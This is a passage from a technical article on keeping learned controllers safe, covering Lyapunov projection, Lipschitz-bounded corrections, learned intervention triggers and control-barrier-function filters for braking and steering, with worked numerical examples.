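
### Two experiments with bad teachers

In the first experiment, the network had to copy the curve sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(7x) while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, limits that the curve exceeds in places. The network learned from 64 random samples per round, and SCPO checked the limits at 64 evenly spaced points between −3 and 3. The trained network followed the curve within the limits and flattened out where the curve exceeded them, with no violations at the checked points. A version that only penalised violations during training did not stay strictly within the limits.

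The second experiment used a simulated object that moves along a line and responds to acceleration commands between −1 and 1. Its position and velocity each had to stay between −15 and 15. The network learned to imitate a "malicious expert", a controller that reacted too aggressively and added random noise to its commands. SCPO checked the Lyapunov condition on a grid of 50 positions by 50 velocities.

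The trained controller moved towards the expert's behaviour while staying within the limits. In sampled tests, it still brought the object to the target from the states where the base controller could, whereas the expert failed to. This is good evidence that projection can filter out harmful training signals, since an unprotected network would have learned the expert's faults along with its speed.

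### Between the grid points

The theorem covers every state in the region, but the grid contained only 2,500 points. The points were about 0.6 apart in each direction, and the nearest to the target were about 0.4 away. SCPO switched the correction off only within 0.01 of the target, so nothing checked the correction between 0.01 and about 0.4 from the target, where the permitted outward push is smallest.

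In the one-dimensional machine, a bad correction could pass a check that leaves out short distances. Suppose engineers check the condition only at distances of 0.4 or more from the target, and the network always outputs +0.1. At x = 0.4 the condition permits an outward push of 0.116, so the network passes there and at every greater distance. But the machine stops at x = 0.2, where the base controller pulls back with exactly 0.1, and it never reaches the target.

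A finer grid would catch this fault, but grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. At 50 points per variable, a machine with six variables needs more than 15 billion points. For a small network, neural-network verifiers can check all the states between grid points, but SCPO's designers say these verifiers do not yet scale to deep networks.

The second experiment also seems to have left no margin between the cost and the allowance. The designers set the allowance to the squared length of the state. If they kept the cost used to design the base controller, which is the squared length of the state plus the squared command, then the lowest cost at any distance equals the allowance, but the theorem requires it to be larger. V is then guaranteed to fall only by the squared command, which can be zero. The controller worked in the sampled tests, but the theorem as stated would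 not cover it even with a perfect grid.

### Limiting how sharply the network reacts

Engineers can avoid checking each update by building the limit on the Lipschitz constant L into the network. L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. In *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation*, Zhou, Pereida and colleagues (2021) used such a network to correct a quadrotor's commands in flight.

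Their proof follows a signal around the loop. The machine's gain γ is an upper bound on how much it magnifies a command on the way to the state. A state of size 1 can produce a correction of size L, which can add γL to the state, which can produce a further correction, and so on. If γL is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total is at most 1/(1 − γL) times the original. The small-gain condition is therefore

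L < 1/γ

The proof also requires the network to output zero when its input is zero, which engineers can arrange by removing the constant terms from its layers. In the one-dimensional example, a steady push of 1 shifts the machine by 2, so the gain is 2 and L must be below 0.5. The Lyapunov condition gives the same limit on outward corrections if engineers keep almost none of the original decrease. But the small-gain condition limits inward corrections equally, which rules out large ones that would bring the machine to its target sooner.

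Zhou and colleagues built their network from layers that cannot amplify a signal, then multiplied the output by the chosen L. The limit holds for any weights, so the network could start from random weights and use any learning rate without making the system unstable. In simulation, an ordinary network of the same size destabilised the system when its learning rate was too high.

A stable loop can still amplify a great deal. In the simulation, γ was 1.12 and L was 0.89, so γL was about 0.997 and the bound permitted amplification by a factor of about 300. The quadrotor had a more useful margin, with an estimated gain of 0.68 and L = 0.8 giving a factor of about 2.2. Zhou and colleagues estimated that gain from the quadrotor's responses to a set of test signals, so the true gain could be higher. The proof holds as long as the true gain is below 1.25.

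In flight, the quadrotor could not balance an upright pendulum with the base controller alone, but it could with the correction. Its typical position error was 8 cm while hovering. When it flew in a circle with a radius of 25 cm, it kept the pendulum upright, but its typical position error was 27 cm, more than the 25 cm error it would have had by staying at the centre. The stability theorem covers only the inner loop, from acceleration commands to the quadrotor's motion. The controller that balanced the pendulum closed a second loop around it, and the flights are the only evidence that this outer loop is stable.

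Recent work extends the approach to larger networks and repeated updates. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives a small-gain test whose size depends on the width of the network's last layer and not on the number of layers, although the test still requires a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) applies a gain condition each time a controller changes, and suggests that the same condition could keep reinforcement learning stable throughout training. *Neural-ESO* (2026) shows that a network with a lower Lipschitz constant needs less stabilising effort from the controller around it. The paper's theorem guarantees that the error ends up within a fixed bound, which is weaker than SCPO's guarantee that the machine settles at its target.

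Some designers only encourage these limits during training. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties when training a correction for a humanoid robot. One discourages sharp reactions, and the other discourages commands that differ much from the base controller's. The paper proves that the correction has a limited Lipschitz constant and a limited size if the weights and commands stay within certain tolerances. But the penalties do not guarantee those tolerances. The penalty on commands applies to an average over the states the robot visits, whereas the proof needs the commands to stay within tolerance in every state. Neither result establishes that the robot and its controller are stable together.

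### Phasing out the base controller

A proof built on the base controller guarantees little in states that the base controller cannot handle. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) added learned corrections to a humanoid robot's walking controller. In one simulated test at 2.25 m/s, the base controller made the robot collide with itself, while the corrected controller kept it walking. V is infinite in any state from which the base controller fails, so SCPO's condition could not have certified that improvement. Jeon and colleagues also found that the learned torques generally opposed the base controller's, particularly just before a foot touched the ground. In the one-dimensional example, the Lyapunov condition most tightly limits corrections that oppose the base controller.

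Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, remove the base controller altogether. Their method, α-RPO, trains a network to drive a one-tenth-scale racing car. The average command during training is

u = (1 − α) · u_base + r

where r is the network's output. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training, so the base controller guides the early laps and has no influence after that. Each change in α alters the effect of the network's commands, which can upset learning. Trumpp and colleagues therefore collect each batch of driving data with α fixed and change it just before the update, so that the update can compensate.

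The base controller follows a planned racing line and needs the car's position on a map. The finished network needs only the car's own sensors, mainly a laser scanner. The table shows average results from simulated five-lap races, with a five-second penalty for each crash.

| Controller | Time on training tracks | Time on unseen tracks | Crashes per lap on unseen tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 53.85 s | 53.67 s | 0 |
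| Base controller with a standard learned correction | 49.84 s | 58.03 s | 0.22 |
| Network trained from scratch | 49.92 s | 51.78 s | 0.07 |
| α-RPO | 46.24 s | 47.11 s | 0 |

Much of α-RPO's advantage over the standard correction comes from one unseen track, the simulated Istanbul track, where the standard correction crashed 1.24 times per lap and took 86.42 seconds. Without Istanbul, α-RPO is still clearly faster on unseen tracks, averaging about 47.4 seconds compared with about 52.3 for the standard correction. The base controller never crashed on any unseen track. Adding a learned correction made it faster on the training tracks but introduced crashes on others.

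On a real track, α-RPO finished five laps in 30.5 seconds, and in 28.1 seconds after extra training on a simulated copy of that track. A network trained from scratch took 34.4 seconds, and a simple controller that steers towards the largest gap took 40.2. Trumpp and colleagues did not race the standard correction on the real car.

α-RPO gains speed but loses the guarantees. Once α reaches 1, the sum no longer contains a trusted command, so limiting r cannot keep the car's command near one. The Lyapunov condition applies to the whole command, so engineers could in principle check it for a standalone network, but they would need a suitable V for the car and a way to cover all its states. Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that α-RPO produces "a non-verifiable neural policy".

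AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, keeps a certified safe controller in place permanently and gives it more weight as risk rises. At a weight of 0.7, the safe controller supplies 70 per cent of the command, and the variance of the network's random exploration falls to 9 per cent of its usual value. At a weight of 1, the safe controller acts alone. Cao and colleagues derive the weight from an estimate of the safety margin, using the approximation that the margin changes linearly between the network's command and the safe one. If the estimate is too high, the safe controller gets too little weight. They tested the method in simulation and on a real cart that balances a pole.

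## Learned triggers: deciding when to depart from the base controller

AutoSafe's trigger relies on an estimated safety margin. Other triggers use a falling task score, the activity inside a robot's neural network, or a prediction of which controller will do better. All of them can miss a moment that needs correction or raise a false alarm.

### Waiting for performance to fall

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a correction that helps simulated robots recover from faults. The base controller is itself a neural network, trained on a healthy robot and then frozen. The combined command is

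u = u_base + g · c · G · r

where r is the correction, g a soft gate between 0 and 1, c a confidence value between 0 and 0.7, and G a fixed gain of 0.35. Because the terms multiply, the correction has no effect if either the gate or the confidence is zero. With the gate half open and the confidence at its starting value of 0.4, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 7 per cent of the correction gets through.

The gate responds to the reward, the score used to train the base controller. At each update, the software computes a running average

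average = 0.1 · (latest reward) + 0.9 · (previous average)

and compares it with the healthy robot's average. The gate stays near zero while the two are close and opens as the gap persists. A single bad reading moves the average by a tenth of the drop, while a lasting drop moves it 65 per cent of the way in ten updates. The confidence changes more slowly.

The software learns the correction during operation from the difference between the joints' motion and a recording of the healthy robot, with a dead zone like the F-15's. It clips the correction to 0.15 per joint, on a scale where full command is 1. It also discards any correction that, taken over all the joints, opposes the base controller's command. That rule improved recovery in most tests but would have blocked many of the opposing torques that Jeon and colleagues' humanoid learned.

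The researchers weakened the motors to 40–90 per cent of normal strength, added constant offsets to the commands, made the body heavier, damped the joints and changed the ground friction. The controller received no information about the fault. The table shows average total reward over 30 runs at one moderate severity, first for the base controller alone and then with the correction.

| Simulated robot | Weakened motors | Damped joints | Higher friction |
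|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 3,612 → 7,239 | 5,093 → 7,502 | 11,958 → 19,517 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4,542 → 5,622 | 3,816 → 4,728 | 3,796 → 4,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,168 → 13,981 | 10,108 → 15,282 | 11,099 → 19,825 |

The gains range from 20 to 100 per cent. The smallest, for the ant under higher friction, is well within the spread between runs. A rival controller, which was trained on such faults and estimated which one was present, did better on the half-cheetah's motor and joint faults. It did worse on the humanoid than the base controller alone.

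Under some of the most severe faults, the correction made the ant and the humanoid perform worse than the base controller alone. The trigger is poorly suited to preventing this because a low reward opens the gate whether the fault or the correction caused it, so a harmful correction can keep the gate open.

Switching on the correction for a healthy half-cheetah changed the average total reward by less than 0.5 per cent. In another test, the correction grew after a fault appeared and died away once the fault was removed. These results are good evidence about average behaviour, but a brief false activation at a bad moment would barely affect the average. A healthy robot climbing a steep hill might also score below its reference and open the gate.

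*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* proves that the correction never exceeds a fixed size, whatever the fault. It states that "No formal safety or stability guarantees are claimed" for the behaviour of the whole robot.

### Reading the controller's own activations

A drop in reward shows that performance has already fallen. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tries to predict failure earlier, from the base controller's activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers. The base controller is SmolVLA, a network with 450 million parameters that turns camera images and instructions into robot-arm movements, ten steps at a time. For each batch of ten steps, a small classifier reads 720 averaged activations and outputs a risk score. Chen trained the classifier on the first 30 per cent of each attempt, labelled by whether the attempt eventually failed.

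When the score crosses a threshold, a 4.14-billion-parameter network takes over at the next batch and keeps control for at least 30 steps. Chen set the threshold to give false alarms on about 10 per cent of early steps in successful attempts. The software prevents handovers during the first fifth of an attempt and caps the number of triggers.

Chen reports the classifier's accuracy as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.764 over 2,792 attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval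 of 0.70 to 0.84.

An earlier version scored exactly 0.50 because a programming error made the classifier read a stored value that did not change as the robot moved. Chen now checks that the activations vary from step to step. An engineer would want to run the same check in service, since a disconnected trigger can look like a working trigger that has detected nothing.

In the main test, SmolVLA alone failed 646 of 700 simulated attempts, and AEGIS rescued 65 of those failures. Giving the larger network the same share of control at times chosen without the classifier rescued 30, so the timing helped. However, the simulator gives slightly different results on different computers, and when Chen resampled the repeated runs, the typical advantage over timing chosen without the classifier fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5. According to KAIKAKU's *A Backup Reflex for Physical AI*, the project's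 demonstration page, backing up and retrying with SmolVLA rescued 15.5 per cent of the failures, compared with 10.1 per cent for AEGIS.

The page also reports a replay of the classifier on 112 recorded attempts. Early in the attempts, it flagged 62 of the 84 failures and none of the 28 successes, but it later raised an alarm on 22 of the successes. These figures are optimistic because the threshold was calibrated on the same recordings.

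AEGIS also spoiled 10 of the 54 attempts that SmolVLA would have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a condition for when such a trade is worthwhile. If p is the base controller's failure rate, r the share of failures that intervention rescues and d the share of successes that it spoils, intervention helps only when

p > d / (r + d)

For AEGIS, r is about 10 per cent and d about 18.5 per cent, so it raises overall success only if the base controller fails more than 65 per cent of the time. Its base controller, SmolVLA, failed 92 per cent of the time, and AEGIS roughly doubled its success rate, from 7.7 to 15.6 per cent. At the same rates, AEGIS would cut the success of a base controller that succeeded 90 per cent of the time to about 74 per cent. Vasudev and colleagues found this effect in language-model software agents, where a failure predictor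 with an AUROC of 0.94 reduced one model's success by 26 percentage points.

### Acting only where the learner does better

A trigger can instead compare the two controllers. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) trains a learned controller in "shadow mode", alongside a conventional controller that is in control most of the time. The learned controller sometimes takes over, and the paper tests two rules for when it should. In one, the learned controller outputs an extra number and takes over when that number exceeds a threshold. In the other, a critic estimates the future reward of both proposed actions, and the software carries out the one with the higher estimate.

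The task was to move a point across a square to a goal, usually with a wall somewhere in the square. The conventional controller moves the point straight towards the goal, so the point gets stuck if the wall is in the way. After training, the conventional controller still chose more than 90 per cent of the steps. In a mapped example, the learner acted mainly behind the wall. The combination outperformed the conventional controller alone, and an ordinary learner failed to learn the task reliably.

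That is a sensible division of work, but the only effect of a collision in this task was that the point did not move. The critic's first estimates were random, so the second rule handed over more steps early in training, when the learner had trained least. Those steps would be the most dangerous ones on a real machine.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, avoid this by starting with almost all the weight on the safe controller. Their method, RL-AR, mixes the two commands:

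u = β(x) · u_safe + (1 − β(x)) · u_learned

The weight β depends on the state and starts close to 1 everywhere. A network then adjusts it to maximise the critic's estimate of future reward, so β tends to fall in states the system visits often and stay high in rare ones. The safe controller uses an approximate model to plan several steps ahead within safety limits.

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in simulation on four systems: two for blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a cart balancing a pole. Over five runs on each system, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes. Residual policy learning, which adds an unrestricted correction to the same kind of safe controller, averaged between 3.6 and 7.8 failures per 100 episodes. The safe controller alone also had no failures, but RL-AR eventually controlled all four systems better.

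RL-AR's safety depends on the accuracy of the safe controller's model. When Tian and colleagues moved two parameters of the simulated glucose patient far enough from the model's values, all of the first 100 episodes failed, and they traced every failure to the safe controller. Nothing stops β from reaching zero, either. Their theorem limits how much reward the mixture can lose relative to the safe controller, but the limit grows with the number of possible states, so it isn't useful for a machine whose state varies continuously.

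### When most alarms are false

A hypothetical machine runs for 10,000 steps, of which 1 per cent need correction. Its trigger catches 90 per cent of those 100 steps and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the other 9,900. It therefore activates correctly 90 times and falsely 495 times, so only about 15 per cent of its 585 activations are warranted. The table applies the same trigger to machines that need correction more or less often.

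| Steps needing correction | Correct activations | False alarms | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The better the base controller, the larger the share of activations that are false alarms. The AUROC is the same in every row, so it does not reflect this change. When 1 per cent of steps need correction, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half the activations to be warranted.

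A safety bound should therefore hold whatever the trigger outputs, even if the trigger applies the full correction at the worst moment, withholds a needed correction, or switches rapidly between the two. The drifting car's 1 m/s bound on speed error does hold in all these cases, because a trigger can only scale the correction down.

Better triggers would reduce errors but would not remove the need for such a bound. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts a switching rule according to its recent prediction errors. This produced fewer violations in simulation than a fixed threshold, but the paper describes the guarantee as soft. A trigger can also fail together with the controller it monitors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this when a safety filter uses the same corrupted camera images as the planner.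 AEGIS is exposed to the same problem, because a blocked camera would alter the activations that its classifier reads.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) concludes from bounds of this kind that the learned part "sits outside the safety case", the documented argument that a system is safe, so engineers can replace it freely. The paper also points out that if the sensor readings fit two situations that call for opposite decisions, no monitor can determine during operation which decision is correct.

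### The cost of a worst-case bound

A bound strict enough to make every false alarm harmless may leave the correction too weak to help, because raising a fixed limit increases both the error the layer can correct and the error it can cause. Suppose the car climbs a 10 per cent gradient, which slows it by about 1 m/s². If the base controller corrects only for speed, the car settles 2 m/s below its target. A perfect correction limited to 0.5 m/s² can remove only half of that error. Removing all of it requires a limit of 1 m/s², which would also let a faulty layer push the car 2 m/s off its target on a flat road.

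Robotics researchers report the same difficulty. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues that a small correction cannot reach good actions that are far from the base controller's, and that good actions are likely to be that far away when the base controller has learned from few demonstrations. Ma and colleagues add that a small correction is harder to train, because the base command dominates the critic's input and hides the correction's effect.

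But more authority does not always bring more recovery. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the cerebellar controller, adds restrictions one at a time to a correction for a simulated four-legged robot. It counts the steps until the robot regains half of the performance it lost when ground friction rose to 2.1 times normal.

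| Controller | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Base controller alone | not within 4,500 |
| Unrestricted correction | not within 4,500 |
| With a size limit | 3,834 |
| And weakened where it opposes the base controller | 448 |
| And scaled by overall performance | 409 |
| And scaled separately for each joint | 189 |

Here the restrictions made the correction useful. On a real robot arm with weakened actuators, the full method cut recovery time from 498 steps to 401. The benefit shrank under the most severe faults, which left the arm with too little effective control. Jayasinghe and colleagues do not prove that the closed loop is stable.

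Where a correction does need more authority, engineers can base the limit on the machine's state and a proof about the trusted controller instead of a learned trigger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) does this for mobile robots. An untrusted controller may act only in states from which a trusted one can provably recover, so a conservative proof confines it to a small region. The software computes this region during operation for the current conditions, and switches between several trusted controllers to enlarge it. The calculation took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

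## Road vehicles: filters that edit steering and braking commands

How hard a car needs to brake depends on its speed and its distance from what is ahead, so no fixed limit on the braking command suits every situation. A safety filter therefore calculates the limit from the car's current state. The command it edits may come from a learned controller, a conventional one or a driver. In October 2026, engineers at Tongji University in Shanghai published a steering filter that is also used in training the network whose commands it edits. Some of the filter's limits use a control barrier function.

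### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives each state of the machine a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, set out the condition that a controller must meet to keep the machine inside. In its simplest form, with a rate constant k, it reads

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

The margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero and stop shrinking at zero. Even if a controller always uses the full allowance, h decays as exp(−kt) and never reaches zero, so the safe set is invariant.

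Suppose a car's brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². From speed v, full braking stops it in v²/(2·6) metres. If an obstacle is d metres ahead, the distance left over after a full stop is

h = d − v²/(2·6)

The distance d falls at the rate v, while braking at a m/s² shortens the stopping distance at the rate v·a/6, so

dh/dt = −v + v·a/6

Putting this into the barrier condition gives the least braking that the filter permits:

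a ≥ 6 · (1 − k·h/v)

A car travelling at 20 m/s comes round a bend 50 m from a stopped lorry. It needs 33.3 m to stop, so the spare distance h is 16.7 m. With the rate constant k set to 0.5, the filter requires braking of at least 3.5 m/s². It would require 5.5 m/s² at k = 0.1 and no braking yet at k = 2. A larger k lets the car brake later and harder.

### The nearest permitted command

The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one, a_p:

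minimise (a − a_p)², subject to a ≥ 3.5 and 0 ≤ a ≤ 6

If the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more, the filter raises a learned controller's proposal of 2 m/s² to 3.5 and leaves a proposal of 5 unchanged. With several commands, such as front and rear steering angles, each limit is a linear constraint, and the filter picks the allowed combination closest to the proposal. This is a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second.

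The size of the edit depends on how far the proposed command falls short. Braking at 2 m/s² leaves dh/dt 5 m/s below the required value. Each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises dh/dt by 3.33 m/s, so the filter adds 1.5 m/s², for a total of 3.5 m/s². If the car keeps braking at the minimum required rate, that rate rises to about 4.5 m/s² and then falls as the car slows.

### At the edge, and on a slippery road

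The margin h reaches zero if the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when the lorry is 33.3 m away. The rate constant then drops out of the formula, and the filter requires a deceleration of exactly 6 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. If h falls below zero, no available command satisfies the condition.

The figure of 6 m/s² is an assumption about the road as well as the brakes. The table shows what happens from 50 m if the filter still uses 6 m/s² when the road allows less.

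| Braking the road allows | Distance needed to stop | Result at the filter's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Stops in time |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | Hits the lorry at about 2.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | Hits the lorry at about 14 m/s |

On the 4 m/s² road, full braking from the start would have stopped the car just in time. The filter required only 3.5 m/s² at first because its calculation included a 16.7 m margin that did not exist.

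Designers can guard against this by assuming poor grip everywhere, but then the car brakes early on dry roads too. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, start with a cautious allowance for model error and reduce it as evidence accumulates. The software keeps a score, starting at 1, for each smaller allowance. In one of their examples, the score rises by 5 per cent after each step in which the model's error stays within the allowance and falls by 45 per cent after any other step. The software certifies the allowance when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the allowance. If the risk of exceeding the allowance stays at 10 per cent or more, the chance that the software ever certifies it is at most 5 per cent.

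In a simulated maze, a robot with the most cautious allowance took 54.4 seconds on average and never violated the barrier condition. With no allowance it took 48.7 seconds, with a violation rate of 24.9 per cent. One version of the certified method took 51.3 seconds, with a rate of 7.4 per cent, but its target permitted a 30 per cent chance of violation at each step, which is far too high for a car. A certificate obtained on dry tarmac is also poor evidence of safety on ice, and the method allows for changing conditions only if the designers know a bound on how much the risk can rise.

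### Training a steering network with its filter

Steering is more complicated than braking because cornering and braking use the same tyre grip. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChassisOptNet, which controls a simulated car with four-wheel steering. A network takes the car's state and the path ahead and proposes ten successive pairs of front and rear steering angles.

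A safety layer edits each pair. It limits the steering angles and how fast they change. It also limits the combined force on each tyre to the available grip, less a reserve. Finally, it uses barrier conditions to keep the car's motion inside a diamond-shaped region:

|β|/β_max + |γ|/γ_max ≤ 1

Here β is the sideslip angle (between the direction the car points and the direction it travels) and γ is the yaw rate (how fast the car rotates). The more the car slides, the less it may rotate, and vice versa.

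The layer computes each edit by solving a quadratic program with 14 unknowns: the two steering angles and 12 slack variables. A slack variable lets the solution violate a limit in exchange for a penalty. The steering limits have no slack, but the tyre and handling limits do, with a penalty weight of 10,000. In the braking example, slack with that weight would lower the required braking by only about 0.00001 m/s². Slack matters mainly when no command can satisfy every limit. The layer then returns a compromise, and the proof of invariance no longer applies.

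After each edit, the layer uses a simple model to predict the car's motion and applies the next edit to the predicted state. The whole chain is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in one proposed angle would affect all later edits. Training can therefore take the filter into account.

The network first learned to copy an expert controller from 181 successful simulated runs at 30 to 60 km/h. A second training stage penalised predicted risk above an allowance based on the expert's risk, and moved the network's risky proposals closer to the filter's edited commands. In the configuration they tested, Xiong and colleagues did not train the output layer that sets the filter's rate constants and grip reserve.

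They then simulated emergency lane changes at 80 to 90 km/h in CarSim, whose vehicle model is more detailed than the filter's.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average distance from path | Largest sideslip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.46 m | 0.12 m | 8.0° |
| Network with a fixed filter | over 3 m, manoeuvre failed | not reported | not reported |
| Network with the new layer, not trained together | 1.87 m | 0.50 m | 9.5° |
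| Network and layer trained together | 0.34 m | 0.10 m | 8.6° |

Adding a fixed filter to a network that could already change lanes made the network fail at the manoeuvre. A likely reason is that a lane change needs several steering movements in quick succession. An edit to the first leaves the car in the wrong place for the second, and the network had never been trained to recover from edits. Xiong and colleagues report only one setting of the fixed filter, so a better-tuned one might have worked.

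Training the two together solved the problem, and the car followed the path more closely. But it slid slightly more than with the network alone, so the results don't show that the safety layer made it more stable. The results were similar on slippery roads, where the car's average distance from the path was 2.3 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for a conventional predictive controller, but its largest sideslip was 2.7 degrees, compared with 1.1.

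In a sharp turn on a low-grip road, the car briefly went outside the diamond. Xiong and colleagues say they can't give a strict guarantee because they use a simplified model, allow slack and assume that the car's state is known. The layer also needs an estimate of the road's grip, so it could make the same mistake as the braking filter.

### Planning an escape

For straight-line braking, the safest action at the edge of the safe set is obvious, so the barrier function is a simple formula. A car that can also steer round the lorry has no such formula, so a predictive safety filter calculates an escape plan instead. It looks for the command closest to the proposed one after which the car can still follow a plan that respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still where stopping is safe.

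At the next step, the rest of that plan is still available, and the car can remain in the safe final state once it gets there. So if a plan exists at the start and the model is accurate, a plan exists at every later step. Engineers call this recursive feasibility.

With the lorry 50 m ahead, a predictive filter that updates every 0.1 seconds would allow the proposed braking of 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car would be travelling at 19.8 m/s with 48 m left, and full braking would stop it in 32.7 m. This filter interferes less than the barrier filter with k = 0.5, but it leaves less room for error when it acts.

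A simpler design, published in August 2026, shows what can go wrong without such a plan. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) blends steering commands from a learned policy and from model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first command and then plans again. Tian and colleagues' RL-AR also mixes the two commands, but Tatari's design fixes the learned policy's share at about 92 per cent. The software clips the blended command to 0.4 radians, the steering limit. The planner limits how fast its own steering command changes, but nothing limits how fast the blended command changes.

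In 125 simulated runs at 15 m/s, the predictive controller never lost the path, while the learned policy and the blend both lost it in the same three runs. Those runs started at the corners of the training range, where the policy steered to its limit in the wrong direction. In the blend, the predictive controller could contribute at most 0.031 radians of steering, against about 0.37 from the policy. With the same weights in the braking example, a learned controller that proposed no braking would limit the car's braking to 0.46 m/s² even if the predictive controller requested 6 m/s².

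Tatari states that "The hybrid is not a full safety filter". The blend's weight came from tests on an ordinary run, where the score improved steadily as the learned share rose. In the other 122 runs, the blend's average error was about a third lower than the predictive controller's, so a test that leaves out the corners will always favour the learned policy. Tatari suggests lowering the learned share when the car leaves familiar conditions, for instance after other vehicles report ice.

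Tatari also writes out the optimisation that would replace the blend. It limits the steering angle and its rate of change but not the car's position, and it does not require the plan to end in a safe state. The recursive-feasibility argument needs a safe final set, which Tatari intends to add in later work.

### When no command is permitted

A barrier function that ignores the actuators can require more than they can deliver. Suppose the designer uses the distance itself, h = d. Braking does not affect d immediately, only the speed at which it falls, so the designer applies the barrier condition twice, with k = 0.5 each time. The result is

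a ≥ v − 0.25·d

For the car 50 m from the lorry, this requires braking at 7.5 m/s², although the car could stop comfortably at 6 m/s². The stopping-distance version avoids the problem because the designer built the brakes' limit into h. Slack variables are another remedy, but they remove the guarantee.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train a network to choose the rate constant as well as the command. A final layer checks a list of possible corrections and picks the permitted one nearest to the network's output, so the controller does not have to solve a quadratic program at run time. In the braking example, any positive constant gives the same requirement at h = 0, so a poor choice changes when the car brakes but does not move the edge of the safe set. This usefully confines learning to a part of the filter that the guarantee does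 not depend on. But their theorem still requires that a permitted command exists in every state, which the designers have to establish before training starts.

### Noise, sensing error and delay

A noisy sensor can make a filter chatter, switching rapidly between stronger and weaker corrections. Suppose the car calculates its speed from distance readings 0.05 seconds apart. A 10 cm error in one reading changes the calculated speed by 2 m/s. At 50 m from the lorry, the required braking then changes from 3.5 m/s² to about 4.7 or about 2.2 m/s², and the next reading may reverse the change.

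Smoothing the readings before they reach the filter reduces the chatter but introduces lag. If the smoothing has a time constant of 0.5 seconds and the car is closing at 20 m/s, the smoothed distance is 10 m too long. The filter then requires braking of 2 m/s² instead of 3.5 m/s². Malik proves in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) that a machine can cross the true boundary while the smoothed margin is still positive. Malik instead builds the smoothing into the barrier condition, which allows for the lag. In simulations of a third-order system, this kept every run safe and cut the total movement of the command by more than 99 per cent compared with conventional barrier methods.

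A steady sensing error can be worse than noise because it does not average out. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor extending 1 unit either side of the centre line, with position readings that made the robot seem safer than it was. An ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the corridor when the readings were off by as little as 0.1.

The remedy is to tighten the barrier condition by a margin that grows with the command's effect on h. The original safe set then remains invariant under small errors, and larger errors can push the machine only a limited distance outside it. With a large margin, however, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and stopped following its intended path. Too large a margin also makes the command more sensitive to errors in the readings, which reduces the error it can tolerate.

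For the braking car, the simplest form of the remedy adds a fixed amount to the required braking. Adding 0.5 m/s² raises the requirement from 3.5 to 4 m/s² at 50 m. At the edge, it raises the requirement from 6 to 6.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The designer would therefore have to calculate h with a lower braking limit to keep some braking in reserve.

Any delay in braking reduces the margin. If a car at h = 0 is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes 0.2 seconds late, it covers another 4 m before it starts to slow and hits the lorry at about 7 m/s, even on a dry road.

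### How a filter changes stability

The filter's edit depends on the shortfall, which depends on the machine's state. An active filter therefore adds a second feedback loop around the base controller, and the combined loop can be less stable than the base controller's loop alone. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) calculates this effect for linear systems with one safety limit.

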